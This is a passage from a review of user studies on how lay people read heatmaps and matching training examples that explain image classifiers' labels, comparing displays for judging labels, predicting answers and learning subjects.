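Heatmaps helped people in Colin and colleagues' husky and wolf task, where the classifier relied on the background and participants could see this repeatedly in the training photographs. People can therefore sometimes generalise correctly from heatmaps. This works best when the feature has a visible location and people have seen enough varied photographs, including some that the classifier got wrong.

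### Reading strong colour as high confidence

Rescaling makes the red in a Grad-CAM heatmap equally deep whether the network's confidence in its label was high or low. People may still take a deep red patch as a sign of high confidence.

In the experiment with 144 people, Alqaraawi also asked participants to estimate the network's score for a cat or horse on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high", first without a map and then with one. Over all six kinds of map, they were right 17% of the time without a map and 30% with one. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

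The edge detector also improved people's estimates, even though its output contained no information about the score. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from having a second try at the same photograph. The second estimates were significantly better with layer-wise relevance propagation than with Grad-CAM or the edge detector. The same was true of a map that Alqaraawi made by covering rectangles of various sizes. Both kinds of map keep some information about the size of the score, so a low score produces a visibly different picture. Grad-CAM removes this information when it rescales the values.

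People could not work out the score from a Grad-CAM heatmap, but the results do not show exactly what they inferred from the red. With maps, they were right 46% of the time when the score was very high, but only 22% to 23% of the time when it was medium or very low. They may have read strong colour as a sign of the network's confidence, or expected the network to recognise any animal they could recognise themselves. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could show the same heatmap in pale and strong colours and ask for the score each time. If people gave higher estimates for the stronger version, colour would be the cause.

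Grad-CAM was more useful for photographs that Alqaraawi had altered to fool the network without visibly changing the animal. These photographs all had low or very low scores. People estimated the scores better with Grad-CAM heatmaps than with the edge detector's output, perhaps because the red area had moved away from the animal. A displaced heatmap can be a hint that something is wrong, but not a dependable one, because the heatmaps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" that Selvaraju and colleagues made from their altered photograph still located both animals correctly.

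Even a heatmap in which stronger colour does mean a higher score can be hard to read. BagNet adds up the values in each class's heatmap and predicts the class with the highest total, so workers in the *HIVE* studies could identify the prediction by picking the heatmap with the most red and the least blue. Even when the network was right, they managed this only about half of the time. Kim and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps for the leading classes looked too similar for people to tell apart. Printing the probability beside each heatmap would spare people this comparison.

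## How lay people misread matching examples

Unlike heatmaps, matching examples need no colour legend. Someone who gets the label "boxer" with three training photographs of boxers can start comparing at once. But the photographs do not show which features made the network treat the images as similar, or how strongly that similarity supports the label. Users have to guess, and they often guess wrong in predictable ways.

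### The case for examples

People often learn by comparing instances, as a child learns what a dog is by meeting dogs rather than from a definition. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), a position paper about predictions from tables of data, argues that people prefer to understand categories by similarity. An explanation that describes a classifier's boundaries makes them build a mental picture from abstract limits, while an example supplies the picture. One Merlin user whom Kim and colleagues interviewed called examples "much more collaborative" because users could make the comparison themselves.

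Few researchers have tested this argument. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) cites a review in which only about 1% of papers on explaining by past cases included adequate user tests.

Some evidence suggests that people can use examples to predict a classifier's answers. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) showed 149 online workers 60 photographs and asked whether a classifier would label each one as related to baseball. Everyone learned the classifier's answer after each prediction. One group also saw each photograph's neighbours from the 21st photograph onwards. The classifier used features from a convolutional network, and the neighbours were the four closest photographs on a two-dimensional map of those features.

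| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions out of 20, without neighbours | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Correct predictions out of 20, with neighbours from block 2 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| Own labels correct, without neighbours | about 98% | about 98% | about 98% |
| Own labels correct, with neighbours from block 2 | 98.9% | 92.4% | 93.4% |

The neighbours significantly improved people's predictions, although the score of 14.3 is barely above the 14 people would have scored by assuming the classifier was always right. The neighbours helped most when they came from the class the classifier chose, and tended to mislead people when they came from another class.

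Before each prediction, participants said whether they themselves thought the photograph was about baseball. The neighbours also made people worse at this easy task. For one photograph, 56% of those who saw neighbours answered correctly, compared with 99% of the others.

### Five misreadings

| Inference | Why it fails | Sign in a test |
|---|---|---|
| "These photos match because of the dog's face." | The search combines 2,048 features and does not report which ones produced the match. | The user names one shared feature as the reason and rules out the background. |
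| "The program looked at these photos to find its answer." | The software finds the photographs separately, and the network does not use them. | The user expects the label to change if someone deletes the three photographs. |
| "They are all boxers, so the answer is right." | A search within the predicted class can return only that class. | Users accept more wrong labels with examples than without. |
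| "I see no difference, so it must be the same kind." | The difference may be one that only an expert would notice. | Users spot wrong labels in a familiar subject but miss them in an unfamiliar one. |
| "This is what boxers look like." | The search chooses photographs for their likeness to the input, so they may be unusual for the class. | The user expects the program to reject any boxer that looks unlike these three. |

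### Guessing the wrong likeness

A user shown two matching photos of boxers will probably think they matched because of the breed, since the label names it, but the search may have matched the overall look of the pictures. In *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), a search based on cosine similarity often found clothes that looked similar overall but lacked the feature that mattered, returning plain shirts instead of striped ones.

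If all the examples have the same irrelevant background, an attentive user could suspect that the network relies on it. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested whether people draw this conclusion. Their 59 participants saw photographs of people near railway tracks, each with a simulated AI's verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous". As an explanation, they also saw five other photographs that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. The researchers varied whether these five matched the original in four features, and participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

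| Feature | Same in all five photographs | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| What the person was doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

A repeated background should have lowered people's ratings of the AI, because it suggests that the AI would fail in a new place, but it made no significant difference overall. Forty people rated the AI about the same either way, 14 preferred the repeated background and 5 preferred a varied one. An instruction video had explained to them why examples that are too similar are a problem. When the distance from the tracks varied, people gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same.

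Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have answered an easier question, whether a feature is relevant to danger, and ignored the background because it is not. The AI was simulated, and all the photographs came from one railway test site. In real collections, a shared background is usually harder to notice. For instance, the examples might show different scenes that are all sunny.

Marking the matching part removes some of the guesswork, but it can make a wrong label more convincing. Kenny and colleagues showed 163 people 24 mislabelled ImageNet photographs, each with its nearest neighbour. Half of the pairs had a box around the matching part in each photograph. The boxes made a difference only for four ambiguous photographs, whose labels people rated 3.04 out of 5 for correctness with boxes and 2.83 without. In one, the network had labelled a pot pie decorated with lemons as "lemon",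 and the box drew attention to the lemons. "Lemon" is a defensible answer, so the higher rating may reflect better understanding. The evidence is weak because the researchers singled out these photographs after seeing the ratings and used a one-sided test.

### How far human and network similarity differ

Users might guess better if the network's similarity scores matched their own judgments. In *HIVE*, Kim and colleagues compared the two for ProtoTree and ProtoPNet, networks that identify birds by matching regions of a photograph to prototypes, which are small patches from training photographs. Online workers rated how similar the matched parts looked. Their ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52 in two tasks, neither statistically significant.

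Part of this gap may come from the ratings. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that people's answers differ greatly when they have to rate a vague quality numerically. This variation would push the correlation towards zero even if people and the network partly agreed.

The 0.06 figure also describes patches, such as a piece of wing, in a network built around prototypes. Nearest neighbours from ResNet-50 are whole photographs, and there is more reason to expect people and networks to agree about those. Researchers have studied this agreement with an odd-one-out task, in which people and networks choose the most different of three images. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that networks' final layers matched people's choices best and that architecture had little effect. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment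 of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) used 4.7 million human choices about 1,854 kinds of object. It found the closest match in the second-to-last layer, which in ResNet-50 is the feature vector.

However, an odd-one-out task with different kinds of object requires much coarser distinctions than finding the three boxers most like a given boxer. People and a network could agree that a dog resembles a wolf more than a hammer, yet disagree about which of 1,300 boxers comes closest. The HIVE result is therefore a reason to test whole-image neighbours within a class, but it can't be used to estimate how closely they would match people's judgements. A designer could test this by showing people pairs of boxers at different feature distances and asking which pair is more alike.

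### Believing that the network consulted the photographs

Explanations often encourage this belief. The Merlin mock-up described the examples as photographs "the AI model has seen". Kenny and colleagues paraphrase the lemon explanation as the program recognising part of an image it "saw before". In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) write in a figure caption that the nearest neighbours "influenced the classification". The neighbours did so only in the sense that every training photograph helped to set the model's weights.

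None of these researchers measured how many users believe that the network looks up photographs. The mistake matters most when people act on it. Someone who notices a mislabelled example may think that deleting it will correct the network's answer, but deleting it from the stored collection would change only the examples on display. The answer could change only if developers retrained the network without the photograph, and removing one photograph from 1.28 million would rarely make a difference.

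### Taking a shared label as confirmation

Examples can make a wrong label look more plausible even when people know the subject well. Ford and colleagues tested this with 349 people and a convolutional network that reads handwritten digits. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the network's answers were correct. Some saw the three nearest neighbours of each digit, and others saw three unrelated digits in the same layout.

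Wrong answers got higher average ratings with neighbours than without, at 1.82 versus 1.62 in the first experiment and 1.40 versus 1.24 in the second. Ratings of correct answers did not differ significantly. One reason for the higher ratings of wrong answers may be that a badly written 6 labelled "0" was shown with zeros that looked like sixes. All four averages were still low, because nearly anyone can recognise a 6. The wording may also have raised the ratings, since only the group with neighbours read that the program had learned from digits labelled by people.

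People who saw more errors judged each one less harshly. In the first experiment, people gave wrong answers an average rating of 1.23 when 3% of the set was wrong and 1.99 when 60% was wrong, although they trusted the classifier less in the second case. A person can therefore distrust a classifier in general and still be too lenient about a particular answer.

Chiaburu and colleagues found a larger difference in their study of a ResNet-50 that identifies wild bees, a harder subject. They divided 1,200 online workers into six groups and had them identify ten bees. Each group saw the network's label with a different kind of additional information. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the network when it was wrong.

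| Shown with the label | Agreement with wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 47.3% |
| Confidence score | 52.3% |
| Confidence score and concepts (CoProNN method) | 47.7% |
| Confidence score and concepts (TCAV method) | 45.3% |
| Confidence score and three examples chosen by gradient similarity | 63.0% |
| Confidence score and three examples chosen by representer points | 69.1% |

The examples shared the input's predicted species, so they could not contradict the label. People agreed with wrong labels 11 to 17 percentage points more often when they saw examples than when they saw the confidence score alone. Agreement was highest with representer points, which are not selected purely for similarity, and this hints that similarity was not the only thing that persuaded people. But the wrong labels came from only 45 photographs, so a few photographs could account for much of the gap.

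### Missing small differences in an unfamiliar subject

In their 2022 study, Ford and Keane compared familiar digits with the Kannada script to separate knowledge of the subject from other factors. People who grew up with the digits 0 to 9 know that a 2 can have a small loop, while a closed loop at the top makes it an 8, but someone who has never seen Kannada script does not know which loops matter.

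The researchers recruited 96 native English speakers. They trained one convolutional network on familiar digits and another of the same kind on Kannada digits. Before they began, participants saw a typical image of each digit with its name. Each person then judged 21 digits from each set, 12 that the network had labelled correctly and 9 that it had labelled wrongly. Every digit was shown with its three nearest neighbours. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the label was correct, and the researchers counted 4 or 5 as accepting the label and 1 or 2 as rejecting it.

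| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of correct labels | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Average rating of wrong labels | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Correct labels accepted | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 77% | 43% |
| Time per correct label | 11.5 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
| Time per wrong label | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |
| Helpfulness of examples for wrong labels | 3.49 | 3.71 |

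People were only slightly worse at recognising correct labels when the script was unfamiliar, but they rejected fewer than half of the wrong ones. They did not spend longer on wrong Kannada labels than on wrong familiar ones, and they still rated the examples as fairly helpful. Their trust in the system did not differ significantly between the two scripts. A designer who asked only about helpfulness and trust would therefore not have learned that people often failed to reject wrong labels.

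Examples did not make up for missing knowledge in the study, but everyone saw them, so the study does not show whether people would have done better or worse without them. Similar difficulties are likely with birds. One Merlin user with a background in AI worried that examples would "open the door for user error" when species differ only subtly.

### Judging a class from three photographs

A user who does not know the subject has to learn what the class looks like from the examples. *Overlooked and Underutilized* describes the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is to belong to a category by comparing it with a typical member they have in mind. A user who takes three unusual zeros as typical may find that a badly written 6 matches them very well.

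Examples farther from the input can reveal such an error because their position does not depend on the input. Suppose all handwritten sixes and zeros lie on a line, with a typical six at position 0 and a typical zero at position 10. The training set has one zero at each whole number from 5 to 15, and the network labels all three digits in the table as zeros.

| Input | Position | Distance to nearest zero | Distance to typical zero |
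|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary 0 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A badly written 6 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| An unusual 0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The badly written 6 and the unusual 0 each look like a good match when shown beside the nearest zero, and the 6's wrong label hardly stands out. When shown beside the typical zero, the 6 looks clearly different, but the unusual 0 does too, and a user might wrongly reject its correct label.

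In 2025, Ford and Keane tested typical examples on 98 people who judged 36 Kannada digits, half of them mislabelled. One group saw each digit's three nearest neighbours, and the other saw three examples chosen to represent the predicted class.

| | Nearest neighbours | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of wrong labels (1–5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Average rating of correct labels (1–5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
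| Right judgements | 65% | 70% |
| Wrong judgements | 21% | 17% |
| Time per digit | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

Typical examples made people more sceptical of wrong labels and barely changed their ratings of correct ones, so unusual but correct digits caused no noticeable loss overall. People also decided faster with typical examples. Trust, satisfaction and the rated helpfulness of the examples did not differ significantly between the groups, so these ratings did not show which examples served people better.

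The gain was modest, since a rating of 2.49 is still close to the middle of the scale. Ford and Keane caution that the method may work less well on natural photographs.

People who judge a class from three typical examples may still think it more uniform than it is. The typical examples varied less in their distance from the class's median image than the nearest neighbours did (a standard deviation of 0.73 versus 1.03). A typical boxer in profile, for example, gives little idea of how a boxer puppy looks from above.

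### Whether examples teach the subject

Chiaburu and colleagues also used their bee study to test whether explanations teach people the subject, as many Merlin users had hoped they would. Participants identified ten bees alone, then ten with the network's help, then ten more alone. If the explanations had taught them how the species differ, they should have done better in the last part than in the first.

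In all six groups, accuracy rose while people had the network's help and then fell back to about its original level. Even with that help, people who saw examples were no more accurate than those who saw only the label.

Participants had only ten photographs to learn from and, the researchers note, may have been tired by the end. The network was unsure or wrong on half of the photographs, so some examples illustrated the wrong species. The examples also showed only the predicted species, but telling two species apart requires comparing them. *Andrena bicolor* has a fuzzy orange thorax and a shiny brown abdomen, whereas *Andrena fulva* is fuzzy and orange on both. Three photographs of *fulva* do not show a beginner that the abdomen is the distinguishing feature.

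## Choosing between heatmaps and examples

Preference surveys cannot settle the choice between heatmaps and matching examples, because people often like explanations that don't help them. A few studies have given people both forms and measured how well they performed a task. The results differ, mainly because some participants had to decide whether a label was right, while others had to predict which label the classifier would give.

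### Judging whether a label is right

In 2021, Nguyen and colleagues explained a ResNet-34's predictions to 320 online workers whose first language was English. Each person saw a photograph, the network's label and its confidence score, and said whether the label was right. About half judged ImageNet photographs of all kinds, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds.

For each subject, the researchers divided people into five groups of 30 to 35. One group got no explanation. Two groups saw a heatmap, made either by Grad-CAM or by Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small part of the picture that keeps the class score high. A fourth group saw a control heatmap from a program that marks whatever object stands out. This program did not use the classifier, so its heatmap would have been the same for any label. The last group saw the three nearest training photographs from the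 predicted class.

A third of the photographs had the right label and a third had a wrong one. The remaining third also had wrong labels, because the researchers had altered the pixels almost invisibly to fool the network. Someone who always answered "no" would therefore have scored about 67%.

| Shown with the label and confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.4% | 61.7% |
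| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Control heatmap | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, neighbours were significantly better than Grad-CAM and the control heatmap, while the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly from each other. The researchers did not report a significant advantage of neighbours over no explanation. The gap was 3.6 percentage points, which is borderline significant by a rough calculation from the averages and their spread.

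On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with nearest-neighbour examples or Extremal Perturbation than with no explanation or the control heatmap. Scores with Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from scores with no explanation. All five groups scored below the 67% they would have got by rejecting every prediction.

Before each question, everyone also saw a definition of the predicted class and three random training photographs of it, so even the group without explanations had seen examples. The study therefore measures what the nearest photographs add to random ones. It provides little evidence on how examples compare with no examples.

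Better-placed heatmaps would probably not have changed the outcome much. For correctly labelled photographs, people's accuracy correlated at most weakly with how much the heatmap overlapped the object. The correlation was 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and close to zero for Grad-CAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both.

### Why neighbours helped with objects and hurt with dogs

The results for unaltered photographs, separated by whether the network was right, explain much of the difference between the two subjects.

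| | ImageNet: right labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels rejected | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Control heatmap | 83.8% | 60.4% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
| Three neighbours | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

On ImageNet, neighbours improved both rates. They helped most when the network was wrong and its confidence was low: people rejected 88.6% of these labels when they saw neighbours, compared with 78.6% without an explanation and 77.6% with Grad-CAM. If the network labels a bee-eater a "lorikeet", three photographs of lorikeets show a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks. A heatmap mostly highlights the bird, whichever label is right.

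With dog photographs, matching examples made people accept more of the classifier's labels, both correct and incorrect. When the network confuses two breeds, the nearest photographs of the wrong breed may look so similar to the dog in the picture that a lay user cannot see the difference.

With neighbours, participants were no more accurate on dog breeds they said they knew (56.4%) than on breeds they said they did not (57.8%). How similar the competing classes look may therefore matter more than whether a person has heard of them.

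The test also differs from normal use because most of its labels are wrong. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recalculated the results for unaltered photographs, weighting each kind of case by how often it occurs in the full collections. They compared people with a software rule that accepts labels when the classifier's confidence is above a cut-off and rejects the rest.

Heatmaps look better in these figures. On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.8% of the time, and people who saw only the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time. Heatmaps raised this to as much as 88.8%, and neighbours did about as well. But even the control heatmap beat the rule by about six points or more, so at least some of the benefit did not come from information about the classifier.

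On dogs, the rule was right 81.1% of the time. People shown only the confidence score did worse, as did people shown any of the heatmaps, while those shown neighbours did slightly better, at 82.9%. Neighbours thus went from one of the worst displays to the best, although the people and their answers were the same. A display that encourages people to agree with the classifier will look good whenever the classifier is usually right. About 71% of the dog photographs are easy cases that the classifier labels correctly with high confidence, and people with neighbours accepted 97.5% of these labels, compared with 86.7% for people without an explanation.

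The researchers also repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine learning researchers. The six who saw neighbours were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time. With so few people, the gap could be chance, and it would not be statistically significant even if all 330 answers were independent. Still, the result gives no sign that understanding how Grad-CAM works makes it more useful for checking labels.

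### Telling similar species apart

Two later studies tried to make examples more useful for similar classes. In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues tested EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, two classifiers that compare patches of photographs and outline the five best matches. They showed all 709 online workers the label and a confidence score, and asked them the same yes-or-no question. Half of the labels were wrong.

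| Classifier and display | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 81.6% | 65.5% |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier, up to five neighbours | 75.8% | 64.8% |
| EMD-Corr, patches outlined | 78.9% | 67.6% |
| EMD-Corr, same photographs without outlines | 77.7% | 64.1% |
| CHM-Corr, patches outlined | 77.2% | 69.7% |
| CHM-Corr, same photographs without outlines | 77.6% | 65.7% |

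On birds, both displays with outlines were significantly better than every display without them. The outlines themselves must have helped, since people who saw the same photographs without them did worse. With CHM-Corr's outlines, people rejected 53.5% of the wrong labels, compared with 41.2% without an explanation and 33.2% with plain neighbours. But they also accepted slightly fewer correct labels (86.0% versus 89.9% without an explanation).

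In one example, both the nearest-neighbour classifier and CHM-Corr mistook a phoebe for an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw plain neighbours accepted the label, while all three who saw CHM-Corr's outlines rejected it. The researchers suggest that plain neighbours are too similar to the input and to each other to raise doubts. Matches chosen by patches are more varied, and an outline around a piece of background gives people a reason to doubt the label.

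On ImageNet, people did best with no explanation. This seems to contradict the 2021 result, but each group judged a different classifier's answers. Whenever the nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong, photographs close to the input support the mistake, so its errors may be harder to catch. The 2021 study is the closer comparison for explaining an ordinary ResNet-50, even though it used a smaller network and fewer people per group.

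Showing people similar photographs from several classes changes their decisions more than showing them outlines. In the *PCNN* study, Nguyen and colleagues showed 33 lay users five photographs of the predicted bird species, and another 27 the most similar photograph from each of the five most probable species. Half of the sampled predicted labels were wrong.

| | Five photographs of one species | One photograph of each of five species |
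|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 54.6% | 64.6% |
| Right labels accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.3% | 49.3% |

Seeing rival species made people much better at rejecting wrong labels, though they still accepted half of them. The study had no group without examples, but in the 2022 study, people who saw no explanation were right 65.5% of the time on the same collection of birds, about as often as people who saw five species in this study. The two studies used different classifiers and participants, so this is only tentative evidence that showing five species may mostly undo the harm that one-sided examples cause.

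### Predicting the classifier's answer

Yang and colleagues instead showed participants a photograph and two class names and asked which class a ResNet-50 had chosen. Participants knew that the classifier sometimes made mistakes, but not that it was wrong in 100 of the 150 trials, and they never learned whether their predictions were right.

The control group of 76 people saw only the photograph and the class names. Another 66 people also saw two example photographs from each class, and every picture had a heatmap marking the regions important to the classifier.

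| | No explanation | Examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| All predictions correct | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Classifier's right answers predicted | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Classifier's errors predicted | 32.5% | 44.0% |

The pattern in the control group is what belief projection would produce, where people use their own answer as a guess at the classifier's. Participants who always did this and knew every true label would correctly predict 100% of the classifier's right answers, 0% of its errors and 33% of its answers overall. If people do project their beliefs, they should also do it more when the picture seems easy. Yang and colleagues had seven other people rate how familiar each pair of classes was. The more familiar the pair, the better participants predicted the classifier's right answers and the worse they predicted its errors.

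The explanations weakened this habit. All three changes in the table are statistically significant, but the overall gain depends on how often the classifier is wrong in the test. For a classifier that is right 76% of the time, like the standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the same rates would give 72.6% correct predictions without explanations and 70.5% with them. The explanations are useful for alerting people to errors, so they would improve the total only if the classifier were wrong in more than about 36% of cases.

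The experiment had 15 groups with different combinations of labels, examples and maps, so the researchers could also separate the effect of maps from that of examples. Maps improved predictions when the classifier was wrong and made them worse when it was right. Examples made no significant difference on average, and helped mainly when the classifier was right about classes that people did not know well.

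A plausible reason for this division is that people are more familiar with some classes than others. Someone who cannot tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier has no picture of either breed in mind, and examples supply one. A heatmap would not help this person much, because they need to know what the dogs look like to judge whether the classifier used sensible evidence. Most people know what a barn looks like, so if a heatmap of a barn photograph marks the weathervane more strongly than the building, they can suspect that the classifier has answered "flagpole".

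However, both the heatmaps and the examples differed from the usual kind. The maps came from a random-mask method equivalent to RISE, not from Grad-CAM. The researchers computed them from the standard ResNet-50, while the predictions came from their version with a replaced last layer. Bayesian Teaching selected the examples from both classes, instead of taking nearest neighbours. The findings about examples therefore support showing people the rival class, but do not carry over to showing three neighbours from the predicted class.

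Participants also spent only about six seconds on each photograph. With more time, they might have benefited more from five pictures and five maps.

Rong, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *I-CEE*, combined examples with real Grad-CAM heatmaps and tested whether the choice of examples matters. Their method estimates which visual features a person already uses to tell the classes apart, then picks the training photographs whose explanations should correct that person's expectations most. Fifty people studied 20 photographs chosen this way, and another 50 studied photographs chosen by Bayesian Teaching. Both groups then predicted a classifier's labels for 15 new photographs.

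The tailored selection significantly improved accuracy for traffic signs, by 11.5%, but made no significant difference overall for birds. On the six bird photographs that the classifier got wrong, accuracy was 46.3% with the tailored selection and 40.3% with the other. The researchers set up the task so that everyone started with the same gap in knowledge, so they did not test whether the method can adapt to real differences between people. Nobody saw only heatmaps or only examples, so the study does not show which form works better. Some participants found the heatmaps for signs unhelpful because the red area was always a circle covering the whole sign.

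### Where heatmaps have an advantage

Müller's review of 68 user studies, based on a search in February 2024, helps to judge how typical these results are. Ordinary heatmaps did worse in 76% of the 25 studies that compared them with an extended heatmap or another kind of explanation. This figure probably exaggerates the weakness of heatmaps, because in about half of the publications the user study was meant to support a new technical method, and researchers are more likely to publish such a study if the new method wins. Heatmaps also usually did worse than similar images or prototypes, but only seven publications made this comparison.

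Heatmaps did best when people had to find out that a classifier relied on the wrong thing, though this advantage has limits. Müller describes an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues (2022) in which people decided how strongly to recommend a classifier for sale. Heatmaps helped them judge a classifier that had learned a misleading association in its training data, but not classifiers that had learned from wrong labels, had some of their weights reset, or received unfamiliar kinds of photographs. In those cases, people tended to ignore the heatmaps and rely on the labels.

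Heatmaps can also help people learn a subject when used as feedback during practice. Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018) and Wang and Vasconcelos (2023) used them this way to teach people to distinguish similar classes. According to Müller, their participants did better in a later test. A heatmap shows learners where to look, provided that the classifier is right.

Combining heatmaps with examples also looks promising. Six publications in the review supplemented heatmaps with information about what the classifier had detected in a highlighted region, such as similar pictures from the dataset. All six found the combination more helpful than a heatmap alone.

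### What a missed error costs

A display that leads people to reject more wrong labels usually leads them to reject more right ones too, so the better display depends on whether it is worse to accept a wrong label or reject a right one.

Suppose a classifier is wrong in a share $e$ of cases. Compared with display A, display B makes people reject a larger share of wrong labels, by $G$, but also a larger share of right labels, by $L$. If accepting a wrong label costs $r$ times as much as rejecting a right one, B is the better choice when

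$$r > \frac{1-e}{e}\cdot\frac{L}{G}.$$

The classifier in the *PCNN* study was right 88.6% of the time. The table applies the rates from that study to 1,000 bird photographs, of which the classifier labels 886 correctly.

| Display | Wrong labels accepted | Right labels rejected | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, every label accepted | 114 | 0 | 114 |
| Five photographs of the predicted species | 89 | 80 | 169 |
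| One photograph of each of five species | 58 | 179 | 237 |

If an error and a needless rejection are equally bad, the best option is to accept every label and show no explanation. The display with five species prevents 56 of the 114 errors but causes 179 needless rejections, so it is worth showing only if an error is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a needless rejection. Five photographs of the predicted species are the best choice only in a tiny range just below that ratio, so in practice they are never worth showing in this case.

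The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with far fewer wrong labels, which nobody has tested here. They might trust the labels more and reject fewer of them, whether right or wrong. The calculation also treats a rejection as final, whereas a real application could send rejected cases to an expert.

Another way to reduce mistakes is to ask people only about doubtful cases. In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues estimated what would happen if the software accepted its most confident labels and people judged the rest. Averaged over four classifiers, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 85.8% for the software alone to 87.9% for the team. On birds it stayed at 86.8%. The approach helped on ImageNet even without explanations, as accuracy rose by 2.5 percentage points both for ResNet-50 with no explanation and for CHM-Corr with outlined patches.

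### A decision table

The table suggests a starting point for each job. "Neither" means showing the label and a checked confidence score without a heatmap or examples.

| Job | Subject | If a missed error is cheap | If a missed error is costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject a label | Familiar, classes look different | Neither, or nearest neighbours | Nearest neighbours |
| Accept or reject a label | Unfamiliar, or classes look alike | Neither | The nearest photograph from each likely class, with an expert for rejected labels |
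| Predict the classifier's answer | Familiar | Neither | Heatmaps |
| Predict the classifier's answer | Unfamiliar | Examples from each likely class | Examples from each likely class, with heatmaps |
| Find out whether the classifier relies on the wrong thing | Familiar | Heatmaps for many varied photographs | The same, then cover the suspicious region and run the classifier again |
| Learn the subject | Unfamiliar | Heatmaps as feedback during practice | The same, using only labels that an expert has checked |

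The evidence for this advice is uneven. The advice to show neighbours for familiar subjects rests mainly on one study of a ResNet-34 with about 30 people per group. The advice to use heatmaps for predicting errors is based on results with maps made with random masks rather than Grad-CAM, although Grad-CAM also helped people predict the outputs of a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background. There is stronger evidence against showing only neighbours from the predicted class when classes are similar, because these neighbours made people accept more wrong labels for both dogs and birds.

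It is reasonable to use neither heatmaps nor examples when lay users are predicting a classifier's answers about familiar things. They can assume it will answer as they would (belief projection), which works well as long as the classifier is usually right. People without explanations predicted 85% of its right answers. Belief projection stops working when someone needs to know about the errors in advance, for example to decide where the classifier is safe to use.

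The table omits outlined patches because they require a different classifier. A designer who can replace ResNet-50 could consider CHM-Corr for similar species, though it is about 2.6 percentage points less accurate on birds.

A designer can check any recommendation with a small trial. One group sees the label and confidence score, another also sees the explanation, and both judge the same photographs, half of them with wrong labels. The differences between the groups in the two rates are $L$ and $G$ in the formula above, and $e$ is the classifier's error rate in normal use. If the explanation makes people reject fewer wrong labels and more right ones, showing it isn't justified, however the two kinds of error are weighted.

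## Helping people who do not understand

Even a carefully chosen display will leave some people confused. Researchers have tried answering their questions, adding text, and letting them adjust the explanation. These methods often made people feel better informed, but fewer studies checked whether people could then do anything they couldn't do before.

| Remedy | Performance on a task | Self-rated understanding | Trust |
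|---|---|---|---|
| More time with the explanation | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Talking with an expert | Better | Higher | Higher |
| Talking with a specially trained chatbot | Better, in a small study | Higher | Higher |
| Text from a language model | Mixed, in a medical study | Higher | Higher |
| Sliders, labels and image edits | Not reported | No clear change | Not reported |
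| Steering the classifier's attention | No clear change | Not reported | Not reported |

### Talking with an expert

Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a conversation helps more than extra time. Before and after a session, 120 participants used Grad-CAM or LIME explanations of five photographs to choose the best of three networks, and rated the explanations. During the session, everyone saw a screen with a new photograph, the network's label, the explanation, and short descriptions of the network and the explanation method. Half of the participants typed questions to an expert posing as a chatbot, for about 15 minutes on average. The others had a timer in place of the chat and spent 15 minutes with the screen.

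| | Grad-CAM, conversation | Grad-CAM, reading | LIME, conversation | LIME, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best network chosen | 82% → 92% | 81% → 79% | 38% → 53% | 37% → 40% |
| Self-rated understanding (1–7) | 4.17 → 5.43 | 4.07 → 4.40 | 4.03 → 5.30 | 4.57 → 4.60 |
| Usefulness of explanations (1–7) | 5.49 → 6.12 | 5.58 → 5.46 | 5.09 → 5.92 | 5.67 → 5.33 |
| Trust in the explanation method (1–7) | 4.40 → 5.19 | 4.22 → 4.42 | 4.15 → 4.92 | 4.37 → 4.36 |

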